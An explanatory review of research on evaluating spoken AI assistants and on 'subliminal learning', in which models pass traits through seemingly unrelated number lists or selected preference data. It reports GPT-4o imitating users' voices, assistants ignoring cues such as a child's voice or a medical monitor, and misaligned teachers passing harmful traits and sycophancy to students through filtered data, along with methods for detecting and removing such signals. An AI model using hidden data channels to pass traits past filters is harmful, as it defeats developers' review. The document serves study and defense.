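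*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) measured how much a transcript can lose. Mangla built short phone calls in which the right response depended on something other than the words, then transcribed them with Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program. The transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices, such as a person coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds, such as a beeping medical monitor. They also left out the fillers and repetitions that made some callers sound hesitant. An ordinary transcript cannot record pitch, emphasis or the length of a pause.

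Under Mahran's condition, a judge that reads only transcripts must give the same score to any two recordings with the same transcript, even if a listener would clearly hear a difference in tone.

### A classifier for the assistant's voice

OpenAI linked some of the voice imitation to short, often inaudible messages from users, such as when someone coughed or was driving with a lot of background noise. As a precaution, it used example replies during training in a few preset voices recorded with actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio while GPT-4o is speaking and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset voice.

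In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, a recall of 1.0. The tests included other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 across about 20 other widely spoken languages. OpenAI said the system might cut off more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English.

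The classifier may be less precise in everyday use than those figures suggest, because precision depends on how common real changes of voice are. Suppose half the test conversations contained one. A precision of 0.96 with perfect recall would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a change of voice, the classifier would stop about 42 normal conversations for each one it stopped correctly. OpenAI did not report the mix in its tests, so the true figure could be quite different. False alarms of this kind are acceptable for a safety check, since the harm is an interrupted conversation.

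More importantly, the classifier checks who seems to be speaking and not how they speak, so an approved voice can still sound contemptuous or seductive. To detect harmful content, OpenAI ran its existing text filter on transcripts of both sides of the conversation. A further safeguard against erotic and violent speech checked only the transcript of the user's request, and OpenAI had not designed it to cover nonverbal sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots. There was some evidence that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects anyway.

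### Models that listen and talk at once

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Both models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, so a safety check cannot wait for a complete reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks what both sides say during the conversation. If it detects a possible danger, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the conversation. OpenAI does not specify whether these live checks use the sound, a transcript or both, and gives no new figures for a voice classifier.

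The card is clearer about the tests before release. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. OpenAI transcribed each recording, generated a reply and scored the reply for safety, but the card doesn't make clear whether the model was given the recording or the transcript. For a second set, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech, so the model received synthetic audio.

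GPT-Live-1 generally scored better than the model it replaced. On prompts from real users, its score for illicit behavior rose from 0.74 to 0.97. Its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on those prompts, a change that was not statistically significant, but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts. OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models handled badly, so the scores do not reflect failure rates in normal use. Each score covers a topic, such as self-harm or personal data, and none measures tone of voice separately.

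OpenAI's human red teamers, who try to provoke unsafe behavior before release, did test some features of the sound, including childlike voices, impersonation, identifying speakers and altered audio. OpenAI reports that the model already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation without extra training, and that later rounds confirmed its fixes for other problems. The work is hard to compare with the scored tests because OpenAI gives no numbers for it.

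### Same words, different delivery

Developers increasingly score spoken assistants with audio-language models, which accept recordings as well as text and so don't need a transcript. But a model that receives a recording may still rely mainly on the words. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) warns its audio judge not to favor a reply that describes its tone over one spoken in that tone.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) introduces a test that a judge cannot pass consistently by relying on the words. Paralinguistic evidence is whatever speech conveys besides its words, such as tone, rhythm and timing. Each test item has two recordings of the same words and two possible replies. For example, a user says "So they gave the job to Sam" angrily in one recording and sadly in the other. One reply suits the anger and the other suits the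 sadness, although neither names the emotion. A valid judge must choose the reply that suits each recording. A judge that always chooses the same reply for the same words will be right for one recording and wrong for the other, for an accuracy of 50%.

The researchers call this a counterfactual audit. They made 189 such items and tested 11 judges in two ways. In the single-clip test, the judge received one recording and chose between the replies, as it would when scoring a real assistant. In the paired test, it received both recordings and had to match each to a reply. Guessing gives 50% in both tests. The researchers also tried telling the judges to focus only on tone of voice.

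| Judge | Single clip | Single clip, told to focus on tone | Paired | Paired, told to focus on tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.4% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually match two recordings to their replies when it heard both, but with one recording and no instruction it did barely better than chance. In the paired test, the judge has to use each reply once, so a preference for one reply regardless of tone cannot decide the matching. Even a weak sense of how the recordings differ can then be enough to match them correctly. The paired images in the cat and omelet experiments worked in a similar way by keeping the visible scene the same.

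A developer who tested a judge only on pairs would therefore get a misleading result. A real user says something once, in one tone, so the judge has nothing to compare it with. If the judge rates the same reply highest however those words are spoken, training with it will teach the assistant to give that reply to angry and sad users alike.

Audio judges are more reliable when the task is to compare two recordings. *TontaubeV1* (2026), a developers' report on a text-to-speech system, used a Gemini model to compare audiobook readings. The judge and human listeners both favored the new system over one competitor, but by different margins. The judge gave it 82.1% for prosody, meaning the rhythm and melody of speech, and listeners preferred it in 70.25% of choices.

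### When the change of mood matters

Miller and colleagues also tested longer conversations, averaging about ten turns. In each pair of conversations, the words were the same until the final reply, but the user began to sound frustrated at different points. A user might become annoyed after the assistant failed to find a hotel, or only later, after it failed to book a train. The better reply addressed whichever failure caused the frustration.

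All 11 judges scored between 47.3% and 52.9% when given a single conversation and no hint. A hint to look for the moment when the mood changed raised the best score only to 54.5%. When judges had that hint and could compare both conversations, Gemini-3-Flash reached 79.4% and the other three Gemini models scored between 62% and 67%, but judges from other developers stayed near chance.

Conversation length alone does not explain this failure. In an earlier set of conversations, where the judge could find the answer from the user's last turn, Gemini-3-Pro scored 67.6% with the full conversation and 65.0% with the last turn alone. The harder task requires a judge to work out when the user's mood changed and connect the change to what had just happened.

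Five annotators found that task fairly easy. They listened to single conversations, as the judges had, and each chose the better reply 88% to 92% of the time. Scores on the short clips ranged much more widely, from 62% to 100%, and the lowest came from non-native English speakers. Each person judged only 50 items, so 62% is not clearly better than guessing. It is also slightly below what Gemini-3-Pro scored when told to focus on tone. The annotators were students at the researchers' university, and Miller and colleagues do not treat the results as a measure of people's general ability. The results do show that careful listeners can solve the items, and that a developer who relies on human raters for tone should check how well each one hears it.

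### Hearing, mapping and judging

A judge may reach a wrong verdict because it misidentified the emotion, or because it identified the emotion correctly but picked a reply that didn't suit it. To distinguish these errors, Miller and colleagues asked three questions about each item.

- **Hearing:** which of two emotions does the recording express?
- **Mapping:** which reply is better, given a transcript with the correct emotion written beside it?
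- **Judging:** which reply is better, given only the recording?

Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. If only the hearing answer and the verdict are wrong, for instance, the judge could tell what to do but missed the emotion. If only the verdict is wrong, the judge had both skills but did not combine them. The researchers call this a Potemkin failure, after the sham villages of Russian legend. If the judge got one of the first two questions wrong, a correct verdict may be luck or a shortcut.

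The researchers also tried a two-step method. They added the emotion that the judge had named in the hearing test to the transcript, then asked for a verdict from the text. The table gives results for short clips when the judges were told to focus on tone.

| Judge | Hearing | Mapping | Judging from the recording | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
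| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.2% | 96.6% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o mostly failed to detect the speaker's emotion. The Gemini models detected it much more often, but their verdicts did not reflect it. Even when Gemini-3-Pro answered the hearing and mapping questions correctly, its verdict was wrong 26% of the time.

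A simple calculation supports this diagnosis. If a judge hears correctly with probability h and maps correctly with probability m, and the two kinds of error are independent, then naming the emotion first should give an accuracy of

h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

The second term covers cases where two mistakes cancel out. For Gemini-3-Pro, the sum is 0.765 × 0.966 + 0.235 × 0.034, or about 75%, close to the 74.3% it scored with the two-step method. It scored 65.3% from the recording alone, well below what its separate skills should allow.

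The two-step method is therefore an easy way to improve judges that can hear, but someone has to know in advance that emotion is what matters. The hearing test also gave judges two emotions to choose from, one of them correct, and they would not have that help in ordinary use.

In the longer conversations, mapping emotions to replies was also a problem. Gemini-3-Pro identified the emotion correctly in 88.9% of the user's turns when told to look for a change. But when the transcript included the correct emotions, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, so even a perfect description of the tone would have left it well behind the human annotators.

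Most of the recordings were synthetic, which let the researchers change the delivery while keeping the words the same. For the longer conversations, they also used an automatic emotion recognizer to select clear recordings, so natural speech may be harder to judge. When they replaced the short synthetic clips with recordings of human actors, each judge showed much the same pattern of failures. This is reassuring, but the test covered only the short clips, and the researchers had switched to synthetic speech because the actors' emotions were often ambiguous.

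### Recordings, transcripts or both

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that look for unsafe content in spoken conversations. They used GPT-4o to rewrite one turn at a time in 100 safe synthetic dialogues, producing 24,000 versions with one unsafe turn each. The unsafe turns covered eight categories, such as harassment and deception, and five levels of severity. The judges scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

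The researchers measured sensitivity by how far the average score fell from the safe dialogues to the unsafe ones. If s₀ is the average for safe dialogues and sᵢ is the average at severity i, then

sensitivity = the smallest of s₀ − s₁, s₀ − s₂, …, s₀ − s₅

A judge therefore gets credit only for what it can do at the level it detects worst.

A transcript can fail even when only the words matter. The most sensitive judge was LLaMA, a text-only model, which scored 0.457 with exact transcripts. Its sensitivity fell to between 0.28 and 0.29 when Whisper supplied the transcripts, even though the larger version of Whisper got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words often carry most of the evidence of danger, so a single error can remove it.

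Adding the recording affected the judges differently. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity barely changed, from 0.229 to 0.231, but the share of severity levels it ordered correctly rose from 0.667 to 0.800. Audio Flamingo 3 scored about 0.28 with a transcript, whether or not it also had the recording, and only 0.154 with the recording alone. MERaLiON was most sensitive with the recording alone, at 0.229. GPT-4o had rewritten the words of each unsafe turn along with its emotion, so exact transcripts contained much of the harm. This gave text-only judges an advantage they would not have in the counterfactual audits.

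In another test, the researchers reversed short stretches of sound, which made the words unintelligible but preserved the rough rise and fall of the speech. Some judges' scores still responded to the delivery, so these judges evidently detect something beyond the words, but this did not consistently improve their judgments.

Human raters who had both the recording and the text recognized about 97% of the unsafe dialogues in a sample, including 90% of the mildest cases. They also marked about 15% of the safe dialogues as unsafe, possibly because they expected to find harm. Their yes-or-no answers can't be compared directly with the judges' scores, but they show that the unsafe turns were clear to people.

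### Cues that assistants hear but do not act on

The assistants have the same problem as the judges. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests that would be harmless from an adult in a quiet room but need a different response because of the voice or setting. For example, if someone who sounds like a child asks how to use a power drill, the assistant should recognize this and suggest adult help. GPT-4o's audio version gave a direct answer every time in the child-voice test, even though the researchers had reminded it that the speaker's identity and delivery might matter.

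The researchers then asked the models directly about the same recordings, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also wrote the cue into the request to test whether the models could respond appropriately to it. Gemini-3-Pro's results show where the difficulty lies.

| Cue | Model recognizes it | Model responds to it | Model responds when it is written down | People recognize it |
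|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% | 98.5% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% | 91.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually recognize a child's voice and identify how to respond to a child, but it acted appropriately in fewer than half the cases. Qwen3-Omni recognized the voice 90% of the time but responded to it only 0.5% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro often missed anger, and even describing the anger in writing raised appropriate responses only to 32%. Much of that failure therefore came from not identifying that it should calm the speaker down first.

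A response earned credit only if it mentioned the cue, so a generally cautious answer did not count. This rule matters little to Gemini-3-Pro's result for the child's voice, because the model answered the question directly in 59.5% of those cases. Wang and colleagues also repeated part of the test with human recordings, and the results differed by at most about three percentage points. Those recordings covered emotion and background sounds, while the child's voice was tested only with synthetic speech.

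By September 2026, the best systems could recognize cues that a transcript leaves out nearly as well as people could. Mangla tested 28 systems on 183 calls in which the words stayed the same but the sound changed the correct action. After a correction for guessing, the four leading systems recognized 77% of cues and volunteers 79%. In one call, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that utility rules require.

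Mangla also tested whether a system that heard a call changed its actions more than a program that only read Whisper's transcript. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 passed. This is consistent with earlier evidence from *Hear2Act* (2026), a set of 480 scenarios about when tone should change an assistant's behavior. According to Mangla, adding the sound to a transcript barely affected the decisions of small open models in that study.

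The comparison with people has weaknesses. It used only about 20 volunteers, and the instructions told them that the caller's voice would reveal the right move. Listeners who checked the recordings identified the intended cue 78% of the time, but only half the time when the cue was sarcasm. Most of the scored recordings had been approved by a Gemini model and never rated by a person. On 61 clips where Mangla could compare the model's judgments with people's, the two agreed only a third of the time.

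Stating the relevant rule in the assistant's instructions and describing the caller's voice in writing each helped. On emotional calls, gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly 40% of the time with no stated rule and 83% of the time when Mangla supplied both the rule and the description. The descriptions came from the specifications for the recordings, so they were more accurate than those a working system would probably have. When the model described the voice itself, it often understated the emotion.

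## Number sequences that pass on a model's traits

A reviewer can see every digit in a list of numbers and still be unable to tell how the list will affect a model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a language model told to love owls could write lists of numbers that made another model prefer owls too. The paper uses the term "subliminal learning" for this effect, in which a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it.

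The effect matters for distillation, which is training one model to imitate another's outputs. Developers often filter out unwanted material during distillation, but a filter can only remove what it can detect, and these lists don't mention owls.

### From teacher to student

The experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a trait, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) or with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation). The teacher then continues short number sequences, and a filter discards any answer that is not a plain list in the right format. The second copy, the student, starts without the trait and trains on the remaining lists. Finally, the researchers ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

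*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the lists and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published paper, reports that with GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favorite named it 12% of the time. This comparison shows that training on just any numbers would not have changed the answers as much.

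Preferences also passed through computer code, and harmful traits passed through numbers. In one experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still began to produce harmful outputs.

Another version of the experiment is closer to what developers do. A misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned anyway, while students of aligned teachers did not.

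If the numbers contained an ordinary clue about owls, any capable model might learn from it. To test this, Cloud and colleagues trained students built on different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

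As a further control, the researchers put the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model could not reliably detect the trait. This control now looks less clear-cut, because *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which putting such data in a prompt did shift a model's preferences.

### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

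Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a teacher and student start with the same weights, a single small enough training step to imitate the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input.

The proof is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small step d, so that its weights become θ₀ + d. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to match the teacher's output on some input x. For small steps, outputs change almost in proportion to the weights. Let J be the table of those proportions at θ₀, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by Jd. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by

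s = η JᵀJd

The inner product of the two steps, which multiplies them weight by weight and adds the results, shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. If Jd is not zero, the student moves partly in the direction of that step. The teacher's step lowered the teacher's training loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss, even if x is unrelated to it.

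For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with a teacher's step of d = (3, 1). If raising each weight by one unit changes the output by 1 and −2 respectively, then Jd = 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's step is η(1, −2). The inner product of the two steps is η(3 − 2) = η, which is positive, but the student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's. The theorem therefore guarantees progress on the teacher's overall objective only if Jd is not zero, and it doesn't guarantee that the student copies every trait.

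The teacher and student must share a starting point. If they are unrelated models, most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with the trait, so training the student to reduce that difference doesn't move it toward the trait. The theorem's assumptions also don't fully match the owl experiment, where the teacher got its preference from a prompt and the student took many training steps.

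Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a much simpler network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits and had spare outputs that its training never used. The student saw only random noise and learned to match those spare outputs, yet it could then classify digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the layers that the digit outputs and spare outputs share. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, which also changes its spare outputs. Learning to match them changes the student's shared layers in a similar way. The paper's experiments confirmed that the student needs the same starting weights as the teacher and that the number of spare outputs affects how much it learns.

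How much of a trait passes to a student depends on which inputs and outputs it is trained on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to imitate only the teachers' answers about digits. Two convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow, simpler network passed on about 41% of it. In the terms of the proof, the part of d that concerned clothes had little effect on the outputs for digits. When students were instead trained on noise inputs and spare outputs, they matched their teachers closely until the teachers had moved too far from the shared starting point, as one would expect from a theorem about small steps.

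### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The theorem shows why some transfer is possible, but not how a preference for owls gets into particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier proposals about tokens (the words, word pieces and numbers that a language model reads and writes).

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to separate them, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of an unrelated number such as 087. A teacher that favors owls would output 087 more often, and a student that learned to output 087 would become more likely to output "owl".

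Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different favorites would write different numbers. For example, an owl teacher might continue a list with 654 where a dog teacher would write 655. Training only on divergence tokens preserves the effect, and leaving them out largely suppresses it.

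Entanglement can still exist without being necessary for a trait to pass on. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that a link between an animal and a number may mean that the two vary together in the outputs, that the model stores them in similar directions, that the animal can be read from an internal state, or that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides causal evidence from a different setup, in which a token leaked through its entangled neighbors half the time and never leaked when the researchers removed the entanglement. The paper does not claim that entanglement is the main route for preferences, where divergence tokens may matter more.

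### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues looked at what changes inside the student. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a steering vector is a fixed list that someone adds to the activations to shift the model's behavior. The researchers calculated two such vectors:

v_teacher = average activation with the "love cats" prompt − average activation with a neutral prompt

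v_student = average activation after training on the numbers − average activation before

The two vectors pointed in much the same direction. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors caused the effect. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, while keeping the prompt, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along v_student in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without training.

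This account also helps predict which traits transfer. Among 16 animals, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original Qwen model's stated preferences, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers. According to Blank and colleagues, a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats and also shifts its unrelated outputs in ways that depend on its weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats, but a student with the same weights can recover the vector from the other shifts.

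The explanation is compatible with divergence tokens, which show where the signal is in the data, while the vector describes what that signal changes in the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) connects the two by measuring how much a biased prompt changes the probability of each token. On average, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for 67% of the total change for owl preferences and 71% for malicious responses. A few tokens can therefore supply most of the signal that moves a student in one direction.

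Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the signal depends on accidental features of a model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened the signal if it came from meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives. This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry the signal, although Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that something else may carry it too.

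The two studies disagree about teachers that get their trait from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one to create the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching vector.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the shift that the teacher's own prompt caused. Hadley and Gultepe compared theirs with a vector made from requests such as "Tell me about" a given animal, which may not match that shift. The choice of comparison does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers. The studies mostly used different models, so both findings could be correct for the models tested.

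### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. A W₀ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, but a rank-8 add-on has only 16,000. The student therefore has to fit the number sequences with a much more limited set of changes, some of which may also affect its answers about animals.

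In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students answered "wolf" after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The prompts identified the model as Qwen or as ChatGPT, or were empty. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

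| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The add-on reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles when it was switched on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The student had apparently tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example. A safety test with a different system prompt could therefore miss the preference.

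These results show that the effect is fragile in open models, but it also occurs without LoRA, so "LoRA artifact" is too narrow a description. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only a model's embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into its initial list of numbers. This produced stronger effects than the usual LoRA training, and it worked even in Llama models that had barely responded to that training. The small digit classifiers did not need LoRA either. Restricting what the student can change may matter more than how it is restricted.

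These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives the direction of one small step but not the size of its effect. Blank and colleagues found that the part of each update pointing along v_teacher was weak but consistent. With plain gradient descent, very large updates to a few weights outweighed it, while the optimizer Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, let it build up. They note that other researchers got plain gradient descent to work after tuning, a result they could not reproduce.

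The conflicting results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to reconcile. Nief and colleagues found no effect and Hu and colleagues found very little with standard training, but Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the target animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 number lists, three times as many as the others, and tuned their training settings separately for each model and type of teacher. These differences may explain the gap, though nobody has tested this directly.

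OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unknown how much of this applies to the original GPT-4.1 results. LoRA is common in such services, so an effect limited to LoRA could still reach many users. On current evidence, a developer who trains all of a model's weights has less reason to worry about number lists.

### Reading, filtering and paraphrasing

Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples themselves and found no sign of the traits. Language models prompted to classify the data could not reliably detect them either. Keyword filters fail because the lists contain no keywords. A stricter filter could remove more numbers, but nobody can tell which ones to remove without knowing the trait and the model.

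Rewriting the data is more promising because it disturbs the exact choice of tokens. According to Hadley and Gultepe, earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroyed the signal. But Weckbecker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gisler and colleagues in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases. The results probably differ because different models did the paraphrasing. A neutral model replaces the teacher's word choices with its own, while a biased teacher paraphrasing a text makes new choices that can carry its trait. A developer who uses paraphrasing as a defense would therefore need a model without the trait, which is hard to guarantee when the trait is unknown.

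Another approach is data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a behavior. It compares the change in weights that training on an example would produce with the change that would produce the behavior, such as naming a dog. This comparison doesn't require understanding the example, so in principle it works even on data that nobody can interpret.

Weckbecker and colleagues tested three attribution methods on three models, with three animals for each. For each method, they trained one student on the tenth of the data it ranked highest and another on the tenth it ranked lowest. They scored the method by comparing the gap between these two students with the full effect of subliminal learning. A score of 1 means the gap was as large as the full effect, and 0 means the ranking made no difference.

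The best method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. Whole lists would be easier to remove, but when EK-FAC ranked them, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. With Qwen2.5-3B, EK-FAC worked well for dogs and much less well for elephants, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for such differences.

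Counting divergence tokens usually worked better for individual tokens, but it requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits. Attribution is similarly limited because someone must already suspect a preference for dogs to ask which data caused it.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed STIFLE, a method that can be used without suspecting a particular trait beforehand. They train separate copies of the base model on datasets that cover different tasks but come from the same teacher, and record how each copy's weights change. Tasks such as summarizing news and listing minerals should teach different skills, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time.

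STIFLE looks for a direction of change that is consistent, even if it is small. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the table of how the changes vary together across datasets, the estimated direction is

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

When two directions vary independently, this is the same as taking the change along each one and dividing its average by its variance. Suppose four datasets change the weights along a trait direction by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and along a skill direction by 2, 2, 8 and 8. The averages are 1 and 5, so a simple average would mostly reflect the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9, so dividing by them gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill.

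Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including new ones in which the teacher listed names, colors or minerals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they tested, subtracting some amount of it eliminated the animal preference without hurting performance on the task. Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal when asked about unrelated subjects. This damages the model but gives a reviewer a readable sign of the preference.

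The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret it. The tests covered one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 LoRA and the same system prompt for every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations, such as a back door, would violate the assumption that the trait is consistent. Egan and colleagues argue that an inconsistent trait is less dangerous because students will not acquire it reliably. That seems too optimistic for a back door, which can do damage even if it is triggered only once.

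Hu and colleagues try to recover the trait in words from a single dataset. They look for the system prompt that makes the data most likely. If s\* is the teacher's actual prompt and s is a guess, the average loss on the teacher's data is

loss(s) = constant + average KL(outputs with s\* ‖ outputs with s)

KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. It is zero only when they match, so the true prompt gives the lowest possible loss. In theory, the numbers are enough to identify the instruction used to generate them, even though people cannot find it by reading them.

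Searching every possible prompt is impractical, so the researchers' method, SALVE, first adjusts a string of 128 artificial tokens to make the model as likely as possible to produce the data. These tokens are not words, so SALVE then asks the same model to state its system prompt in English. SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

In 18 of 20 runs on numbers from prompted teachers, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe artificial tokens succeeded in seven runs, and seven other methods never did. One of those seven had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and suggest prompts, and its failure is further evidence that reading the data is not enough. Given SALVE's prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts.

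SALVE also recovered traits from data that had little effect on students under standard training. This helps with the dispute over mechanism because it shows that a trait can be present in the numbers even when a particular student fails to learn it. A student's failure to learn a trait is therefore weak evidence that the dataset doesn't contain it.

The method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, SALVE's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected one that didn't. Hu and colleagues suggest that a generic prompt may sometimes fit the data better. Some changes to a model may have no good short description in English.

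### Hidden signals in preference data

The comparisons used in human feedback training can carry hidden signals too. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on data made with logit-linear selection, a method developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues in 2026. The method only chooses which existing comparisons to keep, without adding new answers or changing any votes.

It starts with a secret prompt, such as an instruction to agree with the user no matter what. For each comparison, it measures how much the prompt increases a model's preference for the answer that won:

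w = [log P(winner | prompt) − log P(loser | prompt)] − [log P(winner) − log P(loser)]

If the difference in log probability is −2.0 without the prompt and −1.5 with it, w is 0.5. The comparison slightly favors the secret instruction, even if neither answer is visibly related to it. The method adjusts these scores for length and keeps the highest-scoring comparisons.

Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 comparisons, about 3%, from a pool of 740,000. They trained five models on them by direct preference optimization, which learns directly from the votes in the comparisons. Depending on the secret prompt, the models became more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random selection. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that had scored the comparisons, so this signal, unlike the one in the number lists, does not depend on shared weights. According to Vo and colleagues,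 Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that different models are more alike in how they represent ordinary language than in how they represent numbers.

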